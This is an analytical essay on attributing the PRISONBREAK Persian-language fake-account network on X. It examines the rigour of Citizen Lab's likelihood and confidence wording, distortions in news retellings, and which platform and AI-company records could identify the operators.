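The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts also received 12 clues about the man, such as the languages he spoke and whether he had a job, and figures for how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the right answer, assuming that the clues were independent. The man most probably belonged to the second-largest tribe, the Conda (46%), followed by the largest, the Dengo (31%).

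ACH made almost no difference to the result. Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose the right tribe, compared with eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would have produced 25%. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm, but the results don't support the idea that a short course in ACH greatly improves accuracy.

The method did change how the analysts worked, in both good and bad ways:

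| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered which clues best separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on its assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a final answer that matched their own earlier scoring | 64% | 100% of the 16 who could be checked |

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed Heuer's central rule and chose a tribe solely by counting the evidence against each one, while 19 added up the evidence for and against. The experiment therefore measured what happens when analysts are trained in ACH and told to use it, which is not quite the same as testing the method as Heuer designed it. Dhami and colleagues think the analysts' own approach has advantages, because supporting evidence is also useful.

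Citizen Lab's table omits the equivalent of tribe sizes, which is how often Israeli agencies, American agencies, exile groups and others run Persian-language networks of fake accounts. An analyst should ask this before looking at the clues. Nobody has reliable figures, partly because researchers know only about networks that have been exposed. But because the table leaves the question out, readers cannot tell what the researchers assumed before they looked at the evidence.

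The tribe experiment also used precise and accurate information, which real investigators rarely have. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave participants evidence that varied in the reliability of its source and the credibility of its content. This is closer to Citizen Lab's problem of deciding how far to trust partly hidden email addresses and an incomplete list of reposts. Karvetski and Mandel found no evidence that ACH improves probability judgements. Participants who used it also gave weight to evidence that only seemed to distinguish between the hypotheses.

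In *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), John Wilcox and David Mandel reviewed seven articles covering six experiments. They concluded that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgement and may harm it, although parts of it may help. They advise intelligence agencies not to require the method. Mandel also co-wrote the tribe study and the study of uncertain evidence, so the review is not independent of that work.

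Heuer claims less for ACH than some of its critics imply. He writes that it improves the odds of a right answer but cannot guarantee one, because the result still depends on fallible judgement and incomplete information. He also says it often makes analysts less sure of their first choice and leaves a record that shows others exactly where they disagree. Some supporters add that it particularly helps groups by giving colleagues a structure for discussing their differences. Dhami and colleagues reply that there is little evidence for this so far, and point to the student groups that used the method together and remained biased.

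Citizen Lab's table supports Heuer's claim about the record. The table does not make the conclusion correct, but it lets readers see that the researchers marked three items differently in the table and in the text, and that only one item counted against the United States. Readers might have missed both problems in an ordinary written argument.

Supporters could also object that the tribe experiment gave the analysts all four possible answers at the start. It therefore could not test Heuer's first step, in which people with different perspectives try to think of every explanation. Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do worse on messy real problems than on their simple one. That is plausible for scoring evidence, but it does not settle whether brainstorming helps people find explanations they would otherwise miss. Heuer cites psychological research showing that people are generally poor at thinking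 of all the possibilities. An Iran specialist or a former influence contractor taking part in that step might well have suggested an exile group or a private Israeli client before Citizen Lab drew its three columns.

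## How confident the researchers said they were

Fittarelli and colleagues reached several conclusions about PRISONBREAK, and they were not equally sure of all of them.

| Conclusion | Their rating |
|---|---|
| The network is coordinated and inauthentic | High confidence |
| A professional team ran it | "Almost certainly" |
| It coordinates at least partly with @TelAviv_Tehran | Medium confidence |
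| The Israeli government ran it, directly or through a contractor | High likelihood |
| The US government ran it | Medium-high likelihood |
| Another government ran it | Low likelihood |

The researchers gave no confidence level for any of the three possible sponsors. "High confidence" applies only to the finding that the accounts are fake and work together. People can easily mistake it for a rating of the case against Israel because it sounds similar to "high likelihood."

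### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence agencies distinguish between likelihood, which is how probable a conclusion is, and confidence, which is how solid the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can say with high confidence that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. Someone guessing which of two strangers will win a chess game might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because seeing the players' past results could change the estimate.

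The US and British governments both publish scales that give rough numerical meanings to words such as "likely". The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued for all US intelligence agencies. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

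| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

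British analysts rate their confidence separately from likelihood, as high, moderate or low. They consider how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. American analysts consider much the same things. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing readers.

Even professionals struggle with the distinction. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), a US government college, reviewed decades of American practice in a paper finished in 2019 and released five years later. They found that agencies disagreed about how to set confidence levels, and that most reports seemed to get "moderate" by default. One cause of the confusion is that the same factors, such as source quality, affect both ratings.

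The two ratings are therefore separate but not independent. The National Intelligence University paper illustrates this with two imaginary countries. Analysts could sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, but not with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade.

An estimate should already allow for what new evidence might show, so the average of all possible later estimates, weighted by their probability, must equal the present one. Someone who is 97% sure can expect at most a 6% chance of later dropping to 50%, even if every other outcome would make them certain (6% × 50% + 94% × 100% = 97%). But someone who is 65% sure could have an even chance of going up to 100% or down to 30%.

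Citizen Lab does not have to follow either standard, and its researchers do not define their own terms. This hardly matters for the finding that the network is fake. The researchers express high confidence in that finding, and in their conclusions they go further and say they could "conclusively determine" that the activity was not spontaneous. High confidence normally leaves some room for error, so "conclusively" is a little too strong, but the evidence from the accounts easily supports "almost certain".

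The missing definitions matter more for @TelAviv_Tehran. "Medium confidence" describes how good the evidence of coordination is, not how probable the coordination is. Elsewhere in the same section, Fittarelli and colleagues write of "likely coordination", which would mean a probability of 55% to 80% on the American scale. Those two ratings are reasonable together, but when they compare possible sponsors, they list the coordination as evidence without either qualification. Their doubts about this link should also have made them slightly less sure about the operator.

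The claim about foreknowledge can mean quite different things depending on the scale used. The researchers call it "highly unlikely" that an outsider with no advance knowledge of the strikes could have prepared the material in time. On the British scale, that phrase means a chance of between one in ten and one in five, though most readers would take it to mean close to impossible.

### Why "high" and "medium-high" cannot both be probabilities

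The three ratings for possible sponsors have a more basic problem. The researchers treat Israel, the United States and a third government as competing answers to who operated the network. If only one can be right, the probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%.

The confidence levels conflict if the words are read in their ordinary sense. If "high" means 80%, "medium-high" 60% and "low" 10%, the total is 150%. Even an 80% chance that Israel was responsible would leave only 20% for everyone else, so an American operation would be "highly unlikely" at best. If an American operation were more likely than not, Israel could not be the leading suspect.

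Smaller probabilities can add up to 100%, such as 55% for Israel, 40% for the United States and 5% for a third government. But then "high" would mean only slightly more likely than not, and "medium-high" would mean less likely than not. These numbers would also give no probability to a private group.

Fittarelli and colleagues do not propose that Israel and the United States ran the operation together, although that could make both ratings true. They present the evidence against American involvement as a reason to consider Israel more likely to be responsible.

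The ratings make more sense as a measure of how well each explanation fits the evidence. Statisticians call the probability of seeing the evidence if a given explanation is true the "likelihood" of that explanation. For example, a wet street is very probable if it has rained or if a cleaning lorry has just passed. Both probabilities can be 90%, because each assumes a different explanation. To work out whether it probably rained, one also needs to know how often it rains and how often the lorry comes.

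Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence about PRISONBREAK has an 80% chance of appearing if Israel ran the network, 60% if the United States did, and 10% if a third government did. The probability of each explanation then depends on what someone believed beforehand:

| Starting belief (Israel / US / third government) | Israel | US | Third government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 53% | 40% | 7% |
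| 60% / 20% / 20% | 77% | 19% | 3% |

This reading fits the researchers' statement that the Israeli explanation is "most consistent with the available evidence". But they never say that this is what they mean by likelihood, and they also call Israeli involvement the "most likely scenario", which sounds like a probability. It is safest to treat the three ratings as a ranking and not attach percentages to them.

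"Most likely" is also weaker than it sounds, because one of three possible answers can be the most likely with just over a third of the probability. The phrase would fit Israel at 90%, but also at 40% if the other two were at 35% and 25%.

### From "directly conducting" to "some kind of connection"

The researchers also describe Israel's role in different ways in different parts of their report.

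| Part of the report | Description of Israel's role |
|---|---|
| Key findings | An agency, or a sub-contractor under its "close supervision", is "directly conducting" the operation |
| Background | The operator is "most likely" a government entity or a private firm "working closely with it" |
| Attribution | Israeli government involvement is the most likely scenario, but "we cannot conclusively attribute PRISONBREAK" |
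| Conclusions | The preparation and timing suggest "some kind of connection to the Israeli state" |

The original PDF, the current web page and a copy of the web page stored in November 2025 all have the same wording on attribution, so the differences do not come from later corrections.

The phrase "directly conducting" is the easiest to misread. In the full sentence, the researchers present this as the explanation that best fits the evidence, not as an established fact. But many people read only the key findings, and "directly" gives the impression that someone had traced the accounts to an Israeli office. It is also an odd word to use with "sub-contractor", because a government that hires a firm is not conducting the operation directly.

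"Some kind of connection" is a much broader claim. It would cover an agency that ran the accounts, an official who told a private group about the Evin strike, or a ministry that supplied a few videos. Because it includes the narrower claim, it is at least as probable, so the researchers could have been fairly sure of a connection and less sure that an agency or its contractor ran the network. Rating the two claims separately might have helped readers.

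The words "close supervision" have even less support. Fittarelli and colleagues had no contract, payment record or instruction showing how anyone managed a contractor. They may have inferred the supervision from the timing, since a firm would need close contact with the government to learn of a strike in advance. But the Evin posts do not prove that the operators had advance notice. In their conclusions, the researchers assume less, mentioning only a private entity that the government had contracted.

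Citizen Lab's statement that "we cannot conclusively attribute" is consistent with its use of "most likely", because an investigator can have a leading suspect without having proof. Quoting only one of these phrases, in support of either side of an argument about PRISONBREAK, gives an incomplete account of the researchers' conclusion.

The evidence supports the middle wording, that the operator was most likely an Israeli agency or contractor, but nobody has proved it. On the British scale, "likely" seems about right, with low to moderate confidence. The researchers lacked account records that could identify the operators, they did not fully compare Israel with private groups, and much of their case depends on a single morning. "Highly likely" would require better evidence that the operators knew about the strike or worked for the state. The broader claim that the operators were Israelis of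 some kind is somewhat more probable, because it includes the possibility of a private project.

Citizen Lab has been less careful with its wording since publication. *Prison Break* (2025), its notice about a podcast interview with Alberto Fittarelli, has the heading "Israeli Disinfo Operations", although the text uses the more cautious "Israel-linked". In the quoted excerpt, Fittarelli calls the campaign "completely artificial, completely synthetic". He is describing whether the support was genuine, which the researchers had already assessed with high confidence, not who ran the accounts.

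### How retellings changed the findings

*Incident 1221* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, states that the researchers assessed "with medium confidence" that Israel was likely involved. They gave that rating only to the link with @TelAviv_Tehran, though it would also be a fairly sensible rating for the Israeli attribution. The entry also combines a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, which American intelligence analysts are not allowed to do.

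Other retellings made the attribution sound firmer. CyberScoop put "likely" in its headline, but its opening sentence omits that doubt and credits the researchers with describing an "Israeli-backed" network, a term that is vague about what Israel did. The article later correctly says the researchers believed that an Israeli agency or a sub-contractor was responsible.

The attribution changed again when the newspaper Iran Daily reprinted the story four days after the report came out. Johnson's *Israeli cabinet likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran* (2025) has the same opening as the CyberScoop article, but "cabinet" replaces "government" in the headline. Taken literally, this would make Israel's ministers responsible as a group, but the researchers presented no evidence about any cabinet decision.

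The researchers wrote that the Israeli government or a contractor "most likely" ran the network, but the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran* (2025) reported their assessment as "very likely". On the American scale, "very likely" means 80% to 95%, whereas "most likely" means only that Israel was a likelier culprit than the other suspects.

International Business Times UK made the largest change. Its article begins accurately with "most likely" but, without reporting any confirmation, ends by calling PRISONBREAK one of the "first confirmed examples of a state-level actor" using such methods against civilians during a war.

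Several of these articles also contain factual errors, some of which make the case against Israel look stronger.

| Retelling | What it has | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| International Business Times UK | The fake gate video appeared at 11:52 and had 46,000 views | It appeared at 12:05, and the views belong to the second video, from 13:05 |
| International Business Times UK and Ynet | The accounts kept Israeli working hours | The hours fit a working day across much of the Middle East |
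| CyberScoop | The war took place in June 2023, and Israel struck Evin on 24 June | The war took place in June 2025, and Israel struck Evin on 23 June |
| Dawn | The network became active in early 2024, and many profile photos were AI-generated | It became active in January 2025, and most of the photos can be found on Pinterest |

International Business Times UK gives the fake gate video the time of the network's first written post about the explosion and the view count of the second video. The wrong time makes the operators seem faster than they were. The phrase "Israeli working hours" is more misleading, because it makes a clue that fits several countries seem to identify Israel.

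Only Ynet makes the researchers sound less sure. It quotes them as writing that the operation was "relatively small" for a country with Israel's cyber and intelligence capabilities. It also says they suggested that an Iranian opposition group or Iranian intelligence could have been responsible.

None of this appears in the PDF or in either copy of the web version, and no other publication in English or Hebrew seems to include the quotation. It also conflicts with the report, in which Fittarelli and colleagues rule out Iran because it was the target. They may have said it directly to a Ynet reporter, although the article uses "wrote" rather than "said". Citizen Lab also published its key findings in Hebrew, but a summary would not normally contain suspects missing from the full report. Until someone finds the original statement, it is safer to attribute these doubts to Ynet than to the researchers.

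The network's small size is only slight evidence against attributing it to Israel. Some 50 accounts with little genuine engagement is a modest effort for a state with Israel's resources, but a small contract would produce a small network, and investigators may have found only part of a larger operation. The size also does not favour Iranian intelligence, which has the resources of a state too.

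## What stayed unidentified, and the data that could settle it

Fittarelli and colleagues could see only what X shows to the public, and the records that would identify an operator are private. Their report leaves six questions open. The table lists the records that could settle each one and who is likely to hold them.

| Open point | What could settle it | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
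| Which Israeli agency was responsible, if any | Orders, budgets, contracts or testimony | The agency, its contractor, insiders |
| Whether a contractor ran the accounts, and which one | Login addresses, phone numbers and device records, then invoices | X, the firm and its bank |
| The email domain behind about half of the accounts | One complete registration address | X and the email provider |
| Whether anyone paid to promote the posts | Advertising bills and the sales records of engagement sellers | X, the sellers and their payment companies |
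| Which AI tools made the videos | Uploaded pictures, prompts and customer accounts | AI companies, unless the operators ran the software themselves |
| Who runs @TelAviv_Tehran | Registration and login records | X, Meta and Google |

X's login records could help settle several of these questions. If they showed that someone had logged in to the accounts from a known firm's office, that would identify the contractor and might explain the email domain, but the client would still be unknown.

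### Why an agency and a contractor look alike from outside

An Israeli ministry that wanted Iranians to see calls for an uprising could hire Persian speakers itself or pay a firm to do the work. Either way, someone would open accounts, subscribe to a video generator and post during office hours, so an outside researcher would see the same activity on X. A contract and a payment would distinguish the two arrangements, but neither would appear on X. Firms in this business also have a commercial reason to hide the connection, because their clients are paying partly for secrecy.

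Even knowing which firm ran an account may reveal little about who hired it. Citizen Lab gives two Israeli contractors as examples, Team Jorge and Archimedes Group, and both had clients in many countries. Their advertised links to Israeli intelligence would not narrow down the possible customers much, since former intelligence officers can set up a company and sell their skills to anyone.

According to Fittarelli and colleagues, journalists and platforms have exposed several private Israeli operators, but relatively little is known about the influence operations that Israel's government, military and intelligence services run themselves. If PRISONBREAK looks like a contractor's work, that may be only because investigators have few government-run operations to compare it with.

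Reused infrastructure could help show whether an agency or a contractor ran the network. A contractor with several clients might well use the same email domain, phone numbers or software for more than one job. If PRISONBREAK's domain had also served fake accounts in an African election, a firm would be a much better explanation than an agency concerned with Iran. Fittarelli and colleagues report no such overlap. Outsiders could look for the same masked address in networks that researchers have already exposed, but a match would be only a lead.

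Identifying the agency depends partly on whether the operators behind the Evin posts knew the target in advance. If they did, their client was probably the military, an intelligence service or someone briefed by one of them. If they only reacted quickly, a civilian ministry with a communications budget is also plausible. Citizen Lab's phrase "unidentified agency" covers all of these.

### What the companies' records would show

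X's most useful records are probably the IP addresses the operators logged in from. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection, and it usually reveals the country and internet provider, and sometimes the organisation. Operators can hide theirs with a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces it with the address of another server. But a team running 53 accounts for months has to use the VPN at every login, and one lapse could reveal its location.

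Device records could connect accounts even if the operators never made that mistake. If a dozen accounts were always used in the same browser on the same computer, one person or team almost certainly ran them. X could then look for other accounts used on that computer, such as @TelAviv_Tehran or a personal account that an employee checked at work.

A complete email address would reveal the domain, and its registration records might show who owned it, but the owner could be a business that sells accounts in bulk. Operators can rent phone numbers, so those might also lead only to a supplier. Most of the accounts date from 2023, so X may already have deleted the login records from that time.

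Citizen Lab says the operators "possibly" paid for promotion. If they bought advertising from X, the company would have a billing name and a payment card. But if they bought reposts from an outside seller, X would have no record of the payment and only the seller could identify the customer.

Advertising can also leave a public record. EU law requires X to keep a searchable repository of the ads it shows in the EU, including who paid for them. PRISONBREAK ads that reached Iranians in Germany should have appeared in it. Jack Poulson used Google's equivalent to trace the Persian-language recruitment ads to a comedian's company in Atlanta. But X only has to keep an ad for a year after last showing it, so an ad that stopped running at the end of the war could have disappeared by late June 2026.

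AI companies may hold the best evidence about the fake Evin prison video. Fittarelli and colleagues checked whether clips were made with AI by looking for visual errors and using online detection tools, including Image Whisperer and Hive, but they do not say which generator the operators used. A company whose software turns pictures into video could search its uploads for the old photograph of the prison gate from which the fake video was probably made. A match would show the company which customer account uploaded the photograph and exactly when.

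An upload before the first strike would practically settle the argument about foreknowledge, but if the first upload was at 11:40, the gate video would no longer be evidence of it. If the operators ran a freely available model on their own computers, no company would have a record of the upload. A company that did have one may since have deleted it.

Other platforms besides X also have relevant data. Someone opened the YouTube channel "The War of Life" on 13 August 2025 and uploaded the altered "Baraye" video the same day, so Google should have the channel's registration details. @TelAviv_Tehran also seems to use a Google email address. If the same person used both Google accounts, that would be far stronger evidence of a connection to PRISONBREAK than the shared videos are. Meta could examine the Instagram account that uses the @TelAviv_Tehran name, and Telegram could examine a channel linked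 in KarNiloufar's X profile.

### Researchers' access to X in 2026

X also limits access to information that is public in principle. For example, it hid almost half of the accounts that had reposted the @TelAviv_Tehran post Citizen Lab studied, and the researchers relied on Clemson's access for their counts across the network.

The European Commission has tried to change this. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that one ground was X's failure to give researchers access to public data. The other two were X's advertising repository, according to EU Reporter, and the misleading blue tick on supposedly verified accounts.

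In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems with data access and advertising. X promised to process researchers' applications faster, provide public data for free, and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public data from the site automatically (scraping). The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) also reports that a board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient. The Commission clarified several points in response and accepted it anyway.

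X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make the changes, and must then submit an independent audit. Elon Musk, X's owner, is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. As of early December 2026, most of the promised improvement in access has yet to happen.

If X keeps that promise, researchers could run several of the tests missing from the PRISONBREAK investigation. They could compare the network with genuine Iranian opposition accounts, separate its weekday posts from its weekend posts, and measure how quickly it reacted to other Israeli strikes. The results could strengthen or weaken the attribution to Israel. The data would not include login addresses or full email addresses, because the promise covers only public data.

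Another part of the DSA, Article 40(4), lets approved researchers request private data through a national regulator. The research has to concern risks within the EU, so a study of an operation aimed at Iranians might not qualify. A researcher could argue that the fake gate video also misled Europeans, since the German broadcaster ARD used it. But the regulator would also have to consider privacy, because if Citizen Lab had wrongly included a real dissident in its list, releasing that person's login records could endanger them.

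The DSA gives researchers even less help with AI tools. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission placed ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules in August 2026. It did so because ChatGPT works as a very large search engine, and this status doesn't entitle researchers to see who made a particular video.

### X's country labels

In November 2025, the month after Citizen Lab's report came out, X added a panel to profiles that anyone can open. It shows the country or region where the account is based, how often it has changed its name, and where its owner installed the app, according to Ynet's *X rolls out location tool, unmasks fake Gaza influencer network*. Nobody seems to have published these details for the PRISONBREAK accounts, although checking any that remain online would take only minutes.

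The labels have exposed false identities elsewhere. RFE/RL's *New X Feature Exposes Who In Iran Is Bypassing State* reports that one account, "Jessica", posted in support of Scottish independence until its label revealed that it operated from Iran, and that it was then deactivated. In March 2026, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, examined eight accounts that posed as Chinese, Russian or North Korean. The labels connected six of them to West Asia, which strongly undercut their claimed identities, but FDD still couldn't tell exactly where the operators were.

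The labels would be harder to interpret for PRISONBREAK. Iran blocks X, so ordinary Iranians usually need a VPN to reach it, and a genuine dissident in Tehran may appear to be in the Netherlands or Germany. Some accounts with an Iranian label have drawn suspicion because their owners seem to have unblocked access, which the state denies to most people. A European label on KarNiloufar would therefore reveal almost nothing. Israeli labels on dozens of accounts would be strong evidence of a link to Israel, because Iranians would have little reason to choose an Israeli server.

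The absence of Israeli labels would be much weaker evidence, because the operators could also use a VPN and had several weeks' warning after Citizen Lab published their account names. According to Fortune (2025), X promised that the feature would become 99.99% accurate, but nobody could independently verify that accuracy. The label for where someone installed the app may be even less useful, since the operators posted mainly through X's website and may never have installed the app.

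X lets users in countries that punish speech harshly show their region instead of their country, so a "West Asia" label could hide whether an office is in Israel or a neighbouring country, the distinction that matters most. If X doesn't offer this option in Israel, the label would be slight evidence against an Israeli office.

### How investigators named STOIC and BlackCore

Two other cases show what it takes to name a firm. Nobody has published evidence that either firm ran PRISONBREAK.

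The first case concerns STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. In 2024 Meta removed a network of fake accounts that posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned citizens". The accounts posted mostly about the war between Israel and Hamas and targeted audiences in the United States and Canada. The operators had tried to hide who they were, but Meta found links to STOIC, banned it and sent it a cease-and-desist order, according to TechSpot.

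OpenAI, whose tools the operators had used, also named STOIC. DiResta points out in *The AI propaganda bots are here* that AI companies can see such work being created, while social platforms see it being distributed. Meta and OpenAI therefore identified the same firm from separate records. Independent researchers had tracked similar activity, but CyberScoop credits only Meta and OpenAI with identifying the firm. Neither X nor any AI company has published a comparable finding for PRISONBREAK.

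Account records had connected the campaign to STOIC, but the link between STOIC and an Israeli ministry came from other evidence. The New York Times reported in June 2024, citing Israeli officials and documents, that the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and allocated about $2 million to it. The ministry denied involvement.

Platform data does not always reveal even the country an influence network came from. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024), Meta's report for the same quarter, covers six newly described networks. It gives a country of origin for five, including the Israeli one, and lists the sixth as "unknown origin". X's private records might therefore fail to settle the PRISONBREAK case too, especially if its operators were careful.

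BlackCore became known through its campaigns and its own material. In March 2026, Viginum, the French government's disinformation watchdog, detected an operation aimed at France's municipal elections. The operation used four websites with shared technical features, according to the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report*. Viginum's chief said technical work had led investigators to BlackCore and that similar methods had appeared in Angola, Togo, Scotland and elsewhere (Stargardter, 2026). This range of targets suggests a firm working for several clients, whereas PRISONBREAK has only one known target.

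In September, Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) examined the firm's digital infrastructure and a training programme for government employees in Angola. Two of its three authors, Alberto Fittarelli and Maia Scott, had also worked on the PRISONBREAK investigation. This time they had something close to the operator's own records. Antipov's Russian summary of the findings, *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис* (2026), describes an internal report and a spreadsheet called "FB Activity".

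The spreadsheet listed publication dates, links, Facebook pages and groups, and the invented person behind each post, so the researchers could compare its entries with real accounts and pages. They confirmed with high confidence that two of the five named people were fake. BlackCore's public website also advertised hundreds of "avatars" and campaigns to suppress unwanted messages. In PRISONBREAK, the researchers started with fake accounts and had to look for the organisation behind them without any document or website from it.

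Citizen Lab could not identify BlackCore's staff or directly confirm that the Angolan training took place, though it judged the programme highly likely. In May, Reuters reporters Stargardter and Satter had found no trace of the firm in Israeli corporate records and could not verify where it was based. Viginum did not establish who commissioned the campaigns, and France asked Israel for help finding out, according to TRT World's *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections*.

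The two cases suggest that investigators are more likely to identify a contractor behind PRISONBREAK than its client. X's login records or a leaked spreadsheet might be enough to name a firm. To show that the Israeli government was the client, investigators would probably need a contract, a payment record or someone who had worked on the project. Journalists have found such people before. Dawn reported that Haaretz and TheMarker relied on sources with direct knowledge of a separate Persian-language campaign run from Israel. Those sources could describe who paid for it, which the posts alone could not have revealed.

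## How X and Israeli officials responded, and what later reporting adds

Fittarelli and colleagues sent X the list of accounts on 30 September 2025, two days before the date on their report, and had no reply by the time they published. As of early December 2026, X is not known to have commented on the network since or announced that it suspended the accounts, and Israeli officials are not known to have confirmed or denied involvement. The press office of the Israeli embassy in Washington did not immediately answer CyberScoop, and Ynet's article on the findings included no official comment.

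X's silence matters more than Israel's because X holds the login records. Two days was a short time to investigate 53 accounts, but X has since had more than a year. A mass suspension would have supported the finding that the accounts were fake, but it would have revealed nothing about the operator unless X also explained where the accounts came from.

Israel would be about as likely to stay silent whether or not it ran the network. Governments rarely admit to covert operations, and if Israel had no part in this one, it might still see little harm in letting Tehran suspect it did. Israeli officials do sometimes deny such reports. Amichai Chikli, the minister of diaspora affairs, denied that his ministry had funded the campaign linked to STOIC, according to Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024). But The New York Times had named Chikli's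 ministry, while Citizen Lab named no agency, so no particular official had an accusation to answer.

Governments can get fake accounts taken down when their own interests are at stake. The Jerusalem Post's *Police remove X accounts involved in attempting to influence election* reports that Israeli police had X accounts removed for trying to influence Israel's October 2026 election before the vote, and that the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, announced a similar move. PRISONBREAK had no comparable opponent because it targeted Iran, which blocks X and is poorly placed to ask the company for help.

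### A separate campaign for Reza Pahlavi

The most detailed later evidence about an Israeli operator concerns a different set of accounts. On 3 October 2025 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz and its business paper, TheMarker, published an investigation to coincide with Citizen Lab's report. The website Noon Post published an Arabic translation, Gur Megiddo's *عودة الشاه* ("Return of the Shah", 2026). Megiddo describes a large Persian-language campaign run from Israel and paid for by a private body that receives government support. Its fake accounts on X and Instagram posed as Iranians, promoted Reza Pahlavi and called for the return of the monarchy.

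Five people with direct knowledge of the project said it had recruited native Persian speakers. Three of them linked the project to a network of pro-Pahlavi accounts that two independent researchers, Nitzan Yasur and Gil Feldman, had already found. Two said the campaign also tried to boost posts by Gila Gamliel, a minister from Netanyahu's Likud party who had hosted Pahlavi in Israel in 2023. Some participants disliked being pressured to promote a politician with money that came indirectly from taxpayers.

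Gamliel's own posts had helped expose the accounts. She published an AI-generated video called "Next Year in a Free Tehran", which Israel National News describes as showing her, Netanyahu, Pahlavi and their spouses walking through Tehran. It drew far more views than most of her posts. The researchers looked at who was spreading it and found users who promoted only material about Iran.

The table compares this campaign with PRISONBREAK.

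| | PRISONBREAK | Pahlavi campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 53 published accounts | Hundreds of suspected accounts, not all from one campaign |
| Age of the accounts | Almost all from 2023, active from January 2025 | Many from 2022, and more than 100 from June 2025 |
| Main message | Overthrow the Islamic Republic | Restore the monarchy under Pahlavi |
| Israeli politicians | No known promotion in 2025 | Boosted Gamliel's posts |
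| Evidence about the operator | Timing, posting habits and content | Five people with direct knowledge |
| Likely operator | Israeli agency or contractor | Private body with government support, using outside suppliers |

Megiddo says that the accounts Citizen Lab found are different from those that promoted Gamliel, so the five sources described who staffed and paid for the Pahlavi campaign. None of them is reported to have said who ran PRISONBREAK.

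The newspapers' investigation is also not fully independent of Citizen Lab's. The newspapers began looking into Israeli campaigns in Persian after a tip from Citizen Lab's researchers, who also shared their PRISONBREAK findings before publication. Megiddo writes that the newspapers verified those findings independently over several weeks, but does not describe the checks. The article also contains the mistake about AI-generated profile pictures that Dawn later repeated.

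### Claimed overlaps between the two campaigns

People familiar with the Israeli campaigns told Megiddo that some PRISONBREAK accounts also showed signs of taking part in the Pahlavi campaign. These accounts occasionally used the hashtag #KingRezaPahlavi, shared Pahlavi's pictures and speeches, and called for the monarchy's return.

If the sources recognised these accounts from their own work, this would be the most direct evidence so far that Israelis ran PRISONBREAK. Megiddo does not explain how the sources knew. Every example in the article was publicly visible on X, and genuine monarchists use the same hashtag and share the same speeches. Two unrelated networks that both wanted a revolution in Iran would probably post some of the same material by chance.

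The overlap also makes it slightly more plausible that an exile group ran the network. One argument against this was that the accounts made no sustained effort to promote a leader. They posted in support of Pahlavi only occasionally, but monarchists trying to appeal to a wider public might do the same.

Megiddo also reports that the Pahlavi network carried posts similar to PRISONBREAK's appeals to go to Evin prison and free relatives. The two teams may have received the same instruction, or the idea may have been obvious to anyone who wanted an uprising. Megiddo does not give the times of the posts, which would help to decide between these explanations. If the Pahlavi accounts posted hours later, they were probably copying PRISONBREAK.

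Megiddo also reports that the parody of the film *Downfall*, with Khamenei in Hitler's place, appeared only on @TelAviv_Tehran and one PRISONBREAK account. That makes the link between them stronger than the 13-minute gap alone suggests, because an unconnected account would have had to notice a single post and copy it almost at once.

The network also had ties to nearly ten Telegram groups that encouraged protests about water, infrastructure and corruption. One fake account, posing as an Iranian woman, ran an Instagram page and a Telegram group that invited real women to share their stories in a "safe space". This invitation slightly weakens the case against the network being an Iranian decoy, because that case relied partly on the network not seeking information from the people it reached. A security service could use such a group to identify dissidents, but an ordinary propaganda team would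 also want real stories to publish.

Megiddo notes that pro-Israel hackers reportedly attacked an Iranian bank tied to the Revolutionary Guards in the first days of the war, around the time PRISONBREAK's operators were telling people to withdraw their money. Nobody has published a comparison of exactly when the posts and the hack occurred. Posts made shortly before the hack would be a second sign of advance knowledge, independent of the Evin evidence, but if they came afterwards, the operators could simply have been following the news.

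### Why the two campaigns should stay separate

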